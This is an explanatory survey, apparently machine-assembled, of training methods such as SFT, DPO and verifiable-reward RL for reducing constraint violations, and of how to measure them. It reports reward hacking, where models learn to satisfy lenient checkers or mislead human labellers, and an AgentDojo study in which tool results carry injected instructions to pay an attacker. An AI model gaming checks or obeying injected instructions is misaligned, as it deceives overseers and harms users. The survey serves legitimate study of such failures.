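# Training methods for reducing constraint violations in language model outputs on verifiable tasks

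## Checkable constraints and the stages of training

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Much of what people want from that text is a matter of taste, but a short program or a database search can check whether it meets some requirements. Developers can train a model to break these checkable requirements less often in several ways, which differ mainly in who or what judges each answer.

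Arithmetic provides the plainest example of a checkable constraint. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that checks a model's outputs against written rules. In one of its sample error reports, the model computed an intermediate value of 7.095 but passed 7.1 to the calculator. This breaks a rule that the number in the call must equal the number computed, so the call fails even if the rounding doesn't change the final answer.

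For code, suppose someone asks for a small Python program that reads a sum from the keyboard and prints the result. The shortest solution passes the typed text to eval(), a built-in function that runs any string as a Python expression. This works on every sum, but it also lets the user run other commands, such as one that deletes files. Ball's code-safety rules forbid eval() and the related exec() outright.

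Citation errors are harder to see on the page. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of reference lists in computing-education papers, describes a reference to a paper titled "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", supposedly in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference. The proceedings contain no such paper, and the auditors found no such title online. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that models attach real authors' names to made-up titles and format the result correctly. A reader therefore has to look the paper up to catch the error.

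### Constraints, checkers and violations

A constraint is a requirement that an output either meets or fails to meet as a matter of fact. This test comes from Ball and covers more than simple rules. For example, judging whether one step in a proof follows from the previous step can be hard and takes some mathematics, but the step either follows or it does not. Whether an explanation is elegant depends on the reader, so elegance is not a constraint. Fixing the context can turn a vague wish into a constraint. People can disagree about what counts as "good medical advice", but a program can check whether an output "recommends only drugs on this hospital's list".

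A checker decides whether an output meets a constraint. It may be a few lines of code that search a program for eval(), a database lookup, or a second language model applying a rubric. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a lookup in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They asked models to supply missing references in biomedical passages, searched four bibliographic indexes for each title, and classed a reference as fabricated when no indexed paper matched. Checkers sometimes make mistakes. A violation is an output's failure to meet a constraint, and the violation rate is the share of outputs that break at least one constraint.

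*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) studies constraints that users write in the prompt, such as a demand to mention a certain word at least three times. It treats a prompt as a task plus one or more constraints that a Python function can verify. Users rarely state the rules in the examples above, such as that a script must not contain eval() or that cited papers must exist, so training has to make following them part of the model's default behaviour.

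A model can break a constraint and still give the right answer, as when the calculator call with 7.1 leads to the correct result after rounding. It can also satisfy the constraint and get the total wrong, if it chooses the wrong operation but passes on exactly the number it computed. Similarly, a citation can meet one constraint and fail another. Topaz and colleagues checked whether papers existed and whether the bibliographic details were right, but not whether a real paper supported the passage that cited it. A citation can also name a real paper but get its details wrong. One model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with an index number that belongs to an orthodontics paper. Topaz and colleagues class that as a partial match rather than a fabrication, so whether it counts as a violation depends on the exact wording of the constraint.

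An answer can meet a constraint without being useful. An empty reply, for example, contains no unsafe code. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, deliberately counts an answer without references as clean, on the ground that declining to cite is honest. Sometimes the constraint and the task conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice, where almost any improvement to the recipe makes the rule harder to follow. A violation rate therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how well the outputs perform the task.

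### The usual order of training

Developers train a model in stages, and the training signal changes from one stage to the next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a now common order: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 models with their data and intermediate versions, so the whole sequence is open to inspection.

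In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, such as web pages, textbooks and code. Training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, using text that nobody has marked as correct or safe. Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

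Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective and changes the data. Each training example pairs an instruction x with a good response y. Only the response counts towards the loss, so training raises log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). The model learns to imitate answers written by people or a stronger model, so SFT teaches it to satisfy a constraint only to the extent that those answers do.

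Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The labels are only comparative, so one answer is preferred even if both break a constraint or neither does.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing that second model with a rule-based program, so the score is the outcome of a check.

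*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs and their failures, gives a practical reason for this order. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. If every attempt fails the check in the same way, they all get the same score, and the update has no basis for favouring one over another. A short round of SFT beforehand can make some of the attempts pass, so that the scores differ. In Verma's search agent, the early queries were so malformed that all of them failed the format check, and a few hundred well-formed examples were enough to get learning started.

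In practice, teams depart from this order fairly often. Verma notes that they tend to skip preference optimisation when a program can check the answer, because a learned judge of quality is easier to fool than a test. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 RL-Zero variant with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining and midtraining, without SFT.

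### Why a base model breaks constraints

A base model is a model that has been through pretraining but none of the later stages, which are collectively called post-training. It can break a constraint simply because it continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes base models as treating an instruction as text to complete. For example, a request for a Python function could be the opening line of a forum thread, and a likely continuation would then be a second question from another user.

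Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers to explain the mistakes. A base model that receives a multiple-choice question followed by the word "Answer" may therefore continue with a wrong option and a sentence on why it is wrong. This is a valid prediction of how the page continues. Chan and colleagues found such passages in a public pretraining corpus, including one on a common mistake in supply-and-demand analysis.

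Careful selection of the training text would not make a base model aim at correctness, because even good textbooks include deliberate errors, which are part of what makes them good. A wrong sum from a base model may therefore be a prediction of such an error rather than a failed attempt at the right answer. This explanation is much less plausible after SFT, because in the training examples a successful response always followed the marker that opens the model's turn.

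The distinction is less sharp in current models than this argument suggests. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A recent base model has therefore been trained on many instructions followed by proper answers, and some of its failures are probably failed attempts to follow instructions.

An output that doesn't attempt the task counts as a violation if the constraint requires something, such as a calculator call or a fixed format, but passes if the constraint forbids something, such as fabricated citations. Naboulsi compared checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different points in its training, and found that the base checkpoints rarely cited anything. Naboulsi warns that their low fabrication rate is partly a failure to follow the instruction and is not evidence of greater care.

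### Two uses of the term "base model"

Many papers also use "base model" for models that have been trained further after pretraining. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for whatever model a reinforcement learning run starts from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among its unmodified base models, although its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions. Both uses can occur in one paper. *PEARL* (2026), on training models to formulate optimisation problems, applies the term to Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning, and also to Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Pyatkin and colleagues apply it to purely pretrained models and, in another comparison, to a model that had gone through both SFT and DPO. Ball labels the results for Llama-4-8B-Instruct "Base model".

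A starting checkpoint is the model from which the training under test begins. It may be a base model, but it is often one that already follows instructions.

The size of a reported reduction depends on which model it is measured from. In an invented example, a base model breaks a constraint in 60 of 100 outputs, SFT reduces this to 30, and a new method applied after SFT reduces it to 10. Violations fell by 83% relative to the base model, but by 67% relative to the SFT checkpoint. The 83% includes the drop from 60 to 30, which came from SFT and may partly reflect the model simply learning to answer the question. Two papers that each report an improvement "over the base model" may therefore not be comparable.

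Developers may already have trained a starting checkpoint on similar rules. The recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models, includes reinforcement learning on prompts with checkable format constraints, according to *OLMo-Detect*. A method applied to a model trained this way has fewer violations left to remove, and a small gain there may be harder to achieve than a large one on a base model. In other cases, there is no figure from before training to compare against. Pyatkin and colleagues report none for their purely pretrained models, which have no chat template, the fixed layout that separates the user's text from the model's reply.

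### Four families of methods

Methods for lowering a violation rate fall into four families, according to where the training signal comes from. In preference optimisation, a person or a model judges which of two answers is better. In principle-based training, a model criticises and revises answers using a written list of rules. The best-known version, Constitutional AI, needs less human labelling, but, as Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) observe in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, its outcome depends on the quality of the rules. In RLVR, the checker's result on the model's own answers is the reward. In verification with correction, a checker finds the answers that fail, a program or a model repairs them, the checker tests them again, and the repaired answers become examples for SFT.

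These pairings of signal and algorithm are typical but not fixed. Researchers can also use a checker, instead of human judgements, to label the preferred answer in a preference pair. Pyatkin and colleagues do this for DPO, pairing an answer that satisfies every constraint with another that breaks at least one. So if DPO on human judgements leaves more violations than reinforcement learning on a checker's verdicts, the difference may come from the algorithm or from the source of the judgements. Separating the two requires an experiment that holds one of them fixed.

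## How violations are detected and counted

Comparing training methods requires counting violations, which a checker does one output at a time. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark, which includes a prompt for a blog post about sleeping well "with at least 400 words". The checker for this constraint is a short function that takes the post and two settings, the relation "at least" and the number 400. It counts the words in the post and returns a pass if there are at least 400 and a fail otherwise, regardless of the quality of the advice.

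Checkers for code and citations both extract something from the output, apply a rule to it and return a verdict. A code checker can parse a script, list the functions it calls and fail the script if eval() is on the list. A citation checker extracts the title from each reference and searches an index for it.

Extraction can go wrong even when the rule is simple. One checker in *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, tested whether a response began with the word "Observando". It treated the # sign that marks a heading as the first word and failed the response. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests models on up to 20 constraints at once, an early version of one checker wrongly treated the line that opens a code block as a short title.

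### Programs, lookups and model judges

A deterministic program gives the same verdict every time it checks the same output, so anyone can repeat the measurement. In two small audits, such programs erred by being too strict. A human annotator for *CAPITU* judged 100 cases without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed with the program on 92. In the other eight, the program had failed an output that the annotator accepted. The annotator agreed with all 53 of the program's passes, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-pass rate of about 5%. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports perfect agreement with human labels for 18 of 19 audited programs, on 15 to 31 outputs each. The other program wrongly failed three of 15 outputs.

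A lookup also cannot distinguish an invented paper from a real one that is missing from the database. For agents, which are models that act through software tools, a checker may compare the final state of a database with the state that a correct run would leave. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared official verdicts with expert judgements on 112 tasks from τ²-Bench Retail, a simulated customer-service benchmark with checks of this kind. The experts disagreed with 11 verdicts. The benchmark had failed eight runs in which the agent did what the user asked and passed three in which it did not. In one of those three, the user wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the user to a human without making the return. Across the four benchmark families in the audit, some of which use model judges, the experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official verdicts (18.5%).

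A model judge can apply rules that no short program can express, but it can miss a large share of violations. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with programs on prompts with five constraints each. The programs found a violation in 42.6% of outputs and the judge in 18.5%. With more constraints per prompt, the figures were 78.7% and 34.3%. Many of these constraints involve counting words or characters, which programs do better than language models, so the comparison probably puts the judge at a disadvantage. But *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a similar weakness in a more natural use, where a model judge screened the conversations of an agent that handled customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns.

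### Counting per constraint or per output

If a prompt carries four constraints and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, the violation rate per constraint is 10%. The violation rate per output depends on how often the failures fall in the same outputs. If the failures are independent, the model meets all four constraints in 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of outputs and violates at least one in the other 34%. The rate per output would be 10% if the failures always coincided and 40% if no output had more than one.

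Counting violations per output instead of per constraint changes how large an improvement appears. Suppose training halves the failure rate on each constraint, from 10% to 5%. With four independent constraints, the share of outputs with at least one violation falls from 34% to 19%, a 46% reduction. With ten, it falls from 65% to 40%, a 38% reduction.

Constraints make one another harder to meet. Harada and colleagues measured how often models met each constraint when it was the only one in the prompt, then multiplied these rates to predict how often an output would meet every constraint. The prediction was off by an average of 0.21 with five constraints and 0.34 with ten. When they used success rates measured with all the constraints present, the error dropped to 0.04 and 0.02. Multiplying therefore predicts the combined rate quite well, but only if the individual rates already include the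 effect of the other constraints. This effect can be large. In a coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a limit on line length 97% of the time when this was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others.

A violation rate per output is hard to interpret without the number of constraints per prompt. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, tested 18 models and found that average accuracy fell from 80.82% on prompts with one type of constraint to 36.76% on prompts with four types. In code tasks, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that most leading models met all the instructions less than half the time when a task had three or more.

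The unit counted can also be a group of prompts. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded each IFEval prompt into a group of ten closely related prompts and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models they tested, but it scored 18.3% lower on this measure than its 95.9% on IFEval.

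### Strict matching, refusals and outputs with nothing to check

A strict rule checks the output exactly as written. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the phrase in bold, the extra asterisks make the match fail. To reduce such false failures, Zhou and colleagues added a loose rule that also checks the response with formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. An opening such as "Sure, here it is:" then no longer causes a failure, but an answer that exceeds its word limit can also pass because removing lines shortens it.

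When Zhou and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 outputs in four ways, the violation rate depended more on the unit of counting than on the strictness of the match. Counted per output, the rate was 23.1% under the strict rule and 20.7% under the loose one. Counted per constraint, it was 16.4% and 14.6%.

A refusal or an empty reply passes any constraint that only forbids something, so some evaluators add conditions to keep useless outputs from passing. For example, *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives a response no credit if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever other constraints it meets.

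Outputs with nothing to check can change the violation rate even more. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Forty answers cite nothing, and the other 60 contain five references each. Twelve of those 60 answers include at least one fabricated reference, and there are 15 fabricated references in total. The violation rate is 12% of all answers, 20% of answers with references, or 5% of references. Now suppose that after training, the model cites sources in only 30 answers, and six of these include a fabrication. The rate over all answers has halved to 6%, but the rate among answers with references is still 20%, so the whole improvement comes from citing less often. Readers can see this only if they know how many outputs contained anything to check.

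### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, and a program checks each type. The types include constraints on length, keywords, capital letters, JSON format and the absence of commas. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three constraints to each basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited the prompts by hand.

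Scores on IFEval are now too high to separate good models. Even models with two billion parameters can score above 80%, and Pyatkin and colleagues attribute much of this to overfitting on the 25 constraint types. They built IFBench to test whether models can follow constraints they were not trained on. It has 58 new types, each again checked by a program, and 300 prompts based on real user conversations. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. When IFBench launched in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

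Scores have risen a lot since then. *IFBench Benchmark*, a live leaderboard from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ranks xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, so even the top model fails about one prompt in six. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 follow with 82.9% each.

The IFBench ranking doesn't closely follow general ability. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which developed the benchmark, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.1%, GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and three Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index at the time. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that labs put most of their post-training effort into coding and tool use, and that precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. The labs have since released newer models.

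Two IFBench scores may not be comparable, because the scoring rule and the number of prompts vary. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, apply the loose rule to each output, while Pyatkin and colleagues use the strict rule when they compare DPO with reinforcement learning. *DIAL* (2026) scores only 219 of the 300 prompts, partly because it drops those whose constraints closely match ones in its training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page lists 294 prompts. Yoon and colleagues also show that a response can pass while hardly addressing the request, so a high score does not guarantee a useful answer.

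### How checker errors distort the rate

Let v be the true violation rate, s the share of violations that the checker catches, and c the share of compliant outputs that it passes. The outputs that the checker fails come from two groups. Real violations that it catches make up s·v of all outputs, and compliant outputs that it fails by mistake make up (1 − c)(1 − v). Hence

measured rate = s·v + (1 − c)(1 − v).

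A checker with s = 0.8 and c = 0.97 catches 80% of violations and wrongly fails 3% of compliant outputs. If the true violation rate is 5%, the checker correctly fails 4% of all outputs and wrongly fails another 2.85%, for a measured rate of 6.9%. If training lowers the true rate to 2%, these shares become 1.6% and 2.94%, and the measured rate is 4.5%. Violations have fallen by 60%, but the measured rate has fallen by only 34%, because nearly all outputs are compliant both before and after training and so the number of false alarms hardly changes. Even a model with no violations would have a measured rate of 3%.

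This checker overstates the true violation rate when that rate is below about 13% and understates it when the rate is higher. A judge that misses most violations can understate the true rate severely. If a judge catches only 20% of violations and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 50%.

Anyone who knows s and c can solve the equation for the true rate:

v = (measured rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

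The two values have to be estimated from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a variance for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. When violations are rare, c matters most. In the example, by their formula, estimating c from 200 compliant outputs leaves the corrected rate uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction, which is as large as the whole fall from 5% to 2%.

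A checker's error rates can also differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models grade answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but the judges' raw verdicts put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points. Comparing a model before and after training has the same problem, because training changes the outputs being checked, so s and c need to be estimated separately for the starting checkpoint and the trained model.

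### Why training makes a checker less reliable

When a checker's verdict serves as the reward, a violation that the checker misses gets the same reward as a compliant answer. Suppose a model produces 100 violations in 2,000 outputs, and the checker catches 80 of them. Training discourages those 80 but not the 20 that the checker misses. If the 80 disappear and the 20 remain, the true violation rate falls from 5% to 1%. If the model instead learns to replace 30 of the 80 with similar violations that pass the checker, the true rate falls only to 2.5%. In both cases, the checker would find no violations.

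*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak model judge with a panel of stronger ones during training on medical questions. The weak judge supplied the reward, and the panel scored the same answers. The rate at which the weak judge gave credit that the panel withheld began near 39% and rose by about 25 points by the end of training. The pattern was the same for models of three sizes.

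Stronger models can also be harder to check without such training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If the share of violations caught (s) fell this far during training while the share of compliant outputs passed (c) stayed at 0.97, the measured violation rate would fall from 6.25% to 3.7% even if the true rate stayed at 5%.

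*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) concludes that a model exploits a checker's leniency only when the leniency concerns something the model is able to do. The researchers trained a model against several deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every output. One flawed checker rewarded recall alone, so citing extra items carried no penalty. The model began to cite more, and its score on that checker reached 0.974, while its score on the exact checker fell from 0.731 before training to 0.692. Training against another flawed checker did no harm.

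*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, recommends scoring the trained model again with checkers that were not used in training. A model that has only learned to satisfy the training checker should pass that checker and fail the others. The survey also warns that a correction for checker error is no longer valid after another round of training, so s and c need to be estimated again.

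### Sample size and training seeds

Small differences between violation rates require many outputs. Suppose two models have violation rates p₁ and p₂, and each answers its own random set of n prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, n must be about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a 5% violation rate from a 2% rate takes just under 600 outputs from each model with a perfect checker. The imperfect checker above would measure those rates as 6.9% and 4.5%, which raises the number to nearly 1,600. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 outputs from each model even with a perfect checker.

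With 300 prompts and violation rates near 20%, as on IFBench, two models' rates must differ by about nine points before the benchmark can reliably distinguish them. The gap between first and second place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard is 0.4 points, or roughly one prompt. Testing both models on the same prompts makes smaller differences detectable, because some prompts are hard for every model and a prompt-by-prompt comparison removes that shared difficulty.

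Using more prompts does not reduce variation between training runs. A training run depends on a random seed, which can affect the order of the examples and the answers the model samples. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, two runs against the exact checker with different seeds ended at 0.838 and 0.905. The gap of 0.067 is almost half the average gain from training, 0.140. A researcher who ran two methods once each could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the methods.

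A rough estimate from only two runs puts the standard deviation at about 0.05. With that much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.03 between two methods would take around 40 training runs of each.

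## Preference optimisation

To make a preference pair, developers usually sample several answers to one prompt, and a labeller (a person, a model or a program) marks one as better than another. Training treats the pair the same way whichever kind of labeller is used, so the model being trained learns about constraints only through the labeller's choices.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler way to do RLHF. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

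loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ).

π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y. π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT checkpoint. The answer's log-ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. β is a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the reference, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

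Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as before training, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ −log 0.622 ≈ 0.47, down from log 2 ≈ 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were 0. With β = 0.2, a gap of 2.5 between the log-ratios would give the same loss as the gap of 5 does here, so a larger β lets the model reach a given loss with less change.

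The formula comes from RLHF, where training maximises a reward minus β times a measure of the model's distance from the reference. For any reward r, the best model satisfies r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. In RLHF, developers commonly assume that a labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The Z terms cancel in this difference, so developers can replace the reward with the log-ratios and don't have to train a separate reward model.

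### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, but the chosen answer is 37% as likely as it was before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than the chosen one.

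Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

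Preference pairs for checkable constraints may be especially prone to this, because a correct and an incorrect solution often differ by a single number. Training against the wrong number could then make the right one less likely too, and a third number more likely. This is conjecture, because these experiments did not include arithmetic.

More training can make displacement worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries for four passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each later pass. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that pulls an answer's probability back up more strongly as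 it falls, the figure after four passes was 51.0%. Developers therefore can't assume that violations are falling because the loss is, and have to sample new outputs and check them.

### People as labellers

Preference labels can be wrong at random or in a consistent direction. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) shows that at the start of DPO, a pair with its labels reversed produces exactly the opposite update to the correct pair. In an idealised case where a random share ρ of labels is reversed, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2ρ of its full size. With 20% reversed, the update keeps 60% of its size and still points the right way, so more data can make up for random errors. It does not remove a consistent bias, because if labellers favour long answers, every additional batch of pairs also pushes the model towards long answers.

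People who compare answers often don't check the arithmetic or open the cited sources. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model outputs and a second group mark specific errors. Factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did. The second group also marked fewer factual errors than the researchers found in the same outputs, and missed more when the text was assertive.

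Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected over 12,000 votes from users who compared answers from models with web search. They estimated a coefficient for how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning votes. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. These are correlations, but DPO on such votes could reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one. The votes are also noisy. Excluding ties, experts agreed with users on 68% of votes, where chance would give 50%, although some of the disagreement probably reflects taste.

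Labellers who could check the cited sources judged answers differently from those in Search Arena. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers with access to the sources chose between answers to scientific questions. An answer's chance of winning was 3.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation by which its citation count exceeded its rival's. Length made no significant difference. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with doctoral training penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. The questions and models also differed from those in Search Arena, so access to the sources may explain only part of the contrast.

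Developers often replace human labellers with a model trained to predict their choices, but this model can exaggerate superficial preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), such models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to isolate features such as length, jargon and list formatting. Human labels can also become less accurate as training proceeds. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people misjudged 31.3% of a model's programs before RLHF and 45.7% afterwards.

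### Checkers as labellers

A confident tone doesn't change the result of a program that counts words or runs a test. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, used such programs to study which preference pairs are most useful for training. They wrote prompts with four to six constraints each, sampled 64 answers per prompt and scored each answer by the share of constraints it met.

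One study used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers to prompts with four constraints each. When the chosen answer met all four constraints and the rejected answer met one, the trained model scored 79.2% on IFEval. When the rejected answer met three instead, it scored 74.1%. Pairs in which the chosen answer met three constraints and the rejected answer met none gave 79.0%, even though every chosen answer contained a violation. The gap in the number of constraints met therefore mattered more than whether the chosen answer met them all.

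It can be hard to find prompts with both a passing and a failing answer to pair. Pyatkin and colleagues note that most models succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones. They still collected pairs for 31,751 prompts. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, beat DPO on the same prompts.

When the checker is a model, its labels are noisy and biased. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained a model to summarise hospital stays, using a second model to check each claim against the patient's records. Even when the checker was more confident that the records contradicted a claim, it was right only about 29% of the time. The researchers therefore compared whole summaries and kept only pairs with a large difference in overall support. They also required both summaries to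 make a similar number of claims, because a vague summary makes fewer claims that can fail the check.

After DPO, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured by the checker that had labelled the preference pairs, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured by GPT-4o. These are reductions of 82% and 45%, so much of the apparent improvement was probably specific to the training checker. In 100 blind assessments of factual faithfulness, two researchers still preferred the trained model's summaries 56 times and the original model's 18 times.

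Training on checker-labelled pairs can also improve results on the training prompts but not on new ones. Lin used models to label answers to questions about images from the MMMU benchmark. Across six combinations of trained model and labeller, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training prompts and fell by 1.4 points on new ones. When Lin kept only pairs in which the labeller was highly confident in the chosen answer, accuracy on new prompts rose by 1.0 point instead. Training on pairs ordered by the true answers raised it by only 0.8 points, so label errors were not the only problem.

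### Policy-Verified Self-Training

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports a controlled test of what the checker's verdict adds to DPO. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools for banking, travel or office work and some tool results contain malicious instructions. For example, a bill might include an instruction to send money to an attacker.

Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of the three areas, and a compiler turned the policies into a gate, a program that allows or denies each tool call. In banking, the gate denies a payment if the user never named the recipient and the recipient does not appear in the account history. Text returned by a tool never counts as something the user said. The gate can also replay a trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, and list every call it would have denied. A trajectory is violating if it contains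 any such call.

The agent, Qwen3-8B, first produced 2,351 trajectories on the training tasks. Yu fine-tuned it on 158 that completed the task without a violation, then applied DPO with 113 pairs. Each pair consisted of a chosen trajectory that was successful and compliant and a rejected one from the same task that contained a violation and ended right after the turn with the first denied call. The DPO controls used the same starting checkpoint and chosen trajectories but different rejected ones.

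For the test, Yu held out 23 user tasks and paired each with every attack in its area, which gave 255 combinations. The table shows results without the gate running. Some runs exceeded the context limit, so each model's results cover about 240 combinations. Figures with ± are means and standard deviations over three training seeds, and the other trained models had one run each.

| Training | Rejected trajectories | Violating trajectories | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
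|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| SFT on successful runs | – | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| SFT on successful, compliant runs | – | 28.8 ± 2.0% | 5.5 ± 1.2% | 40.2 ± 3.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | Violating | 10.3 ± 0.9% | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 39.9 ± 1.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | Any failed run | 20.2 ± 2.8% | 1.2 ± 1.2% | 45.1 ± 0.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | Failed but compliant | 31.9 ± 0.9% | 6.5 ± 1.1% | 41.0 ± 3.4% |
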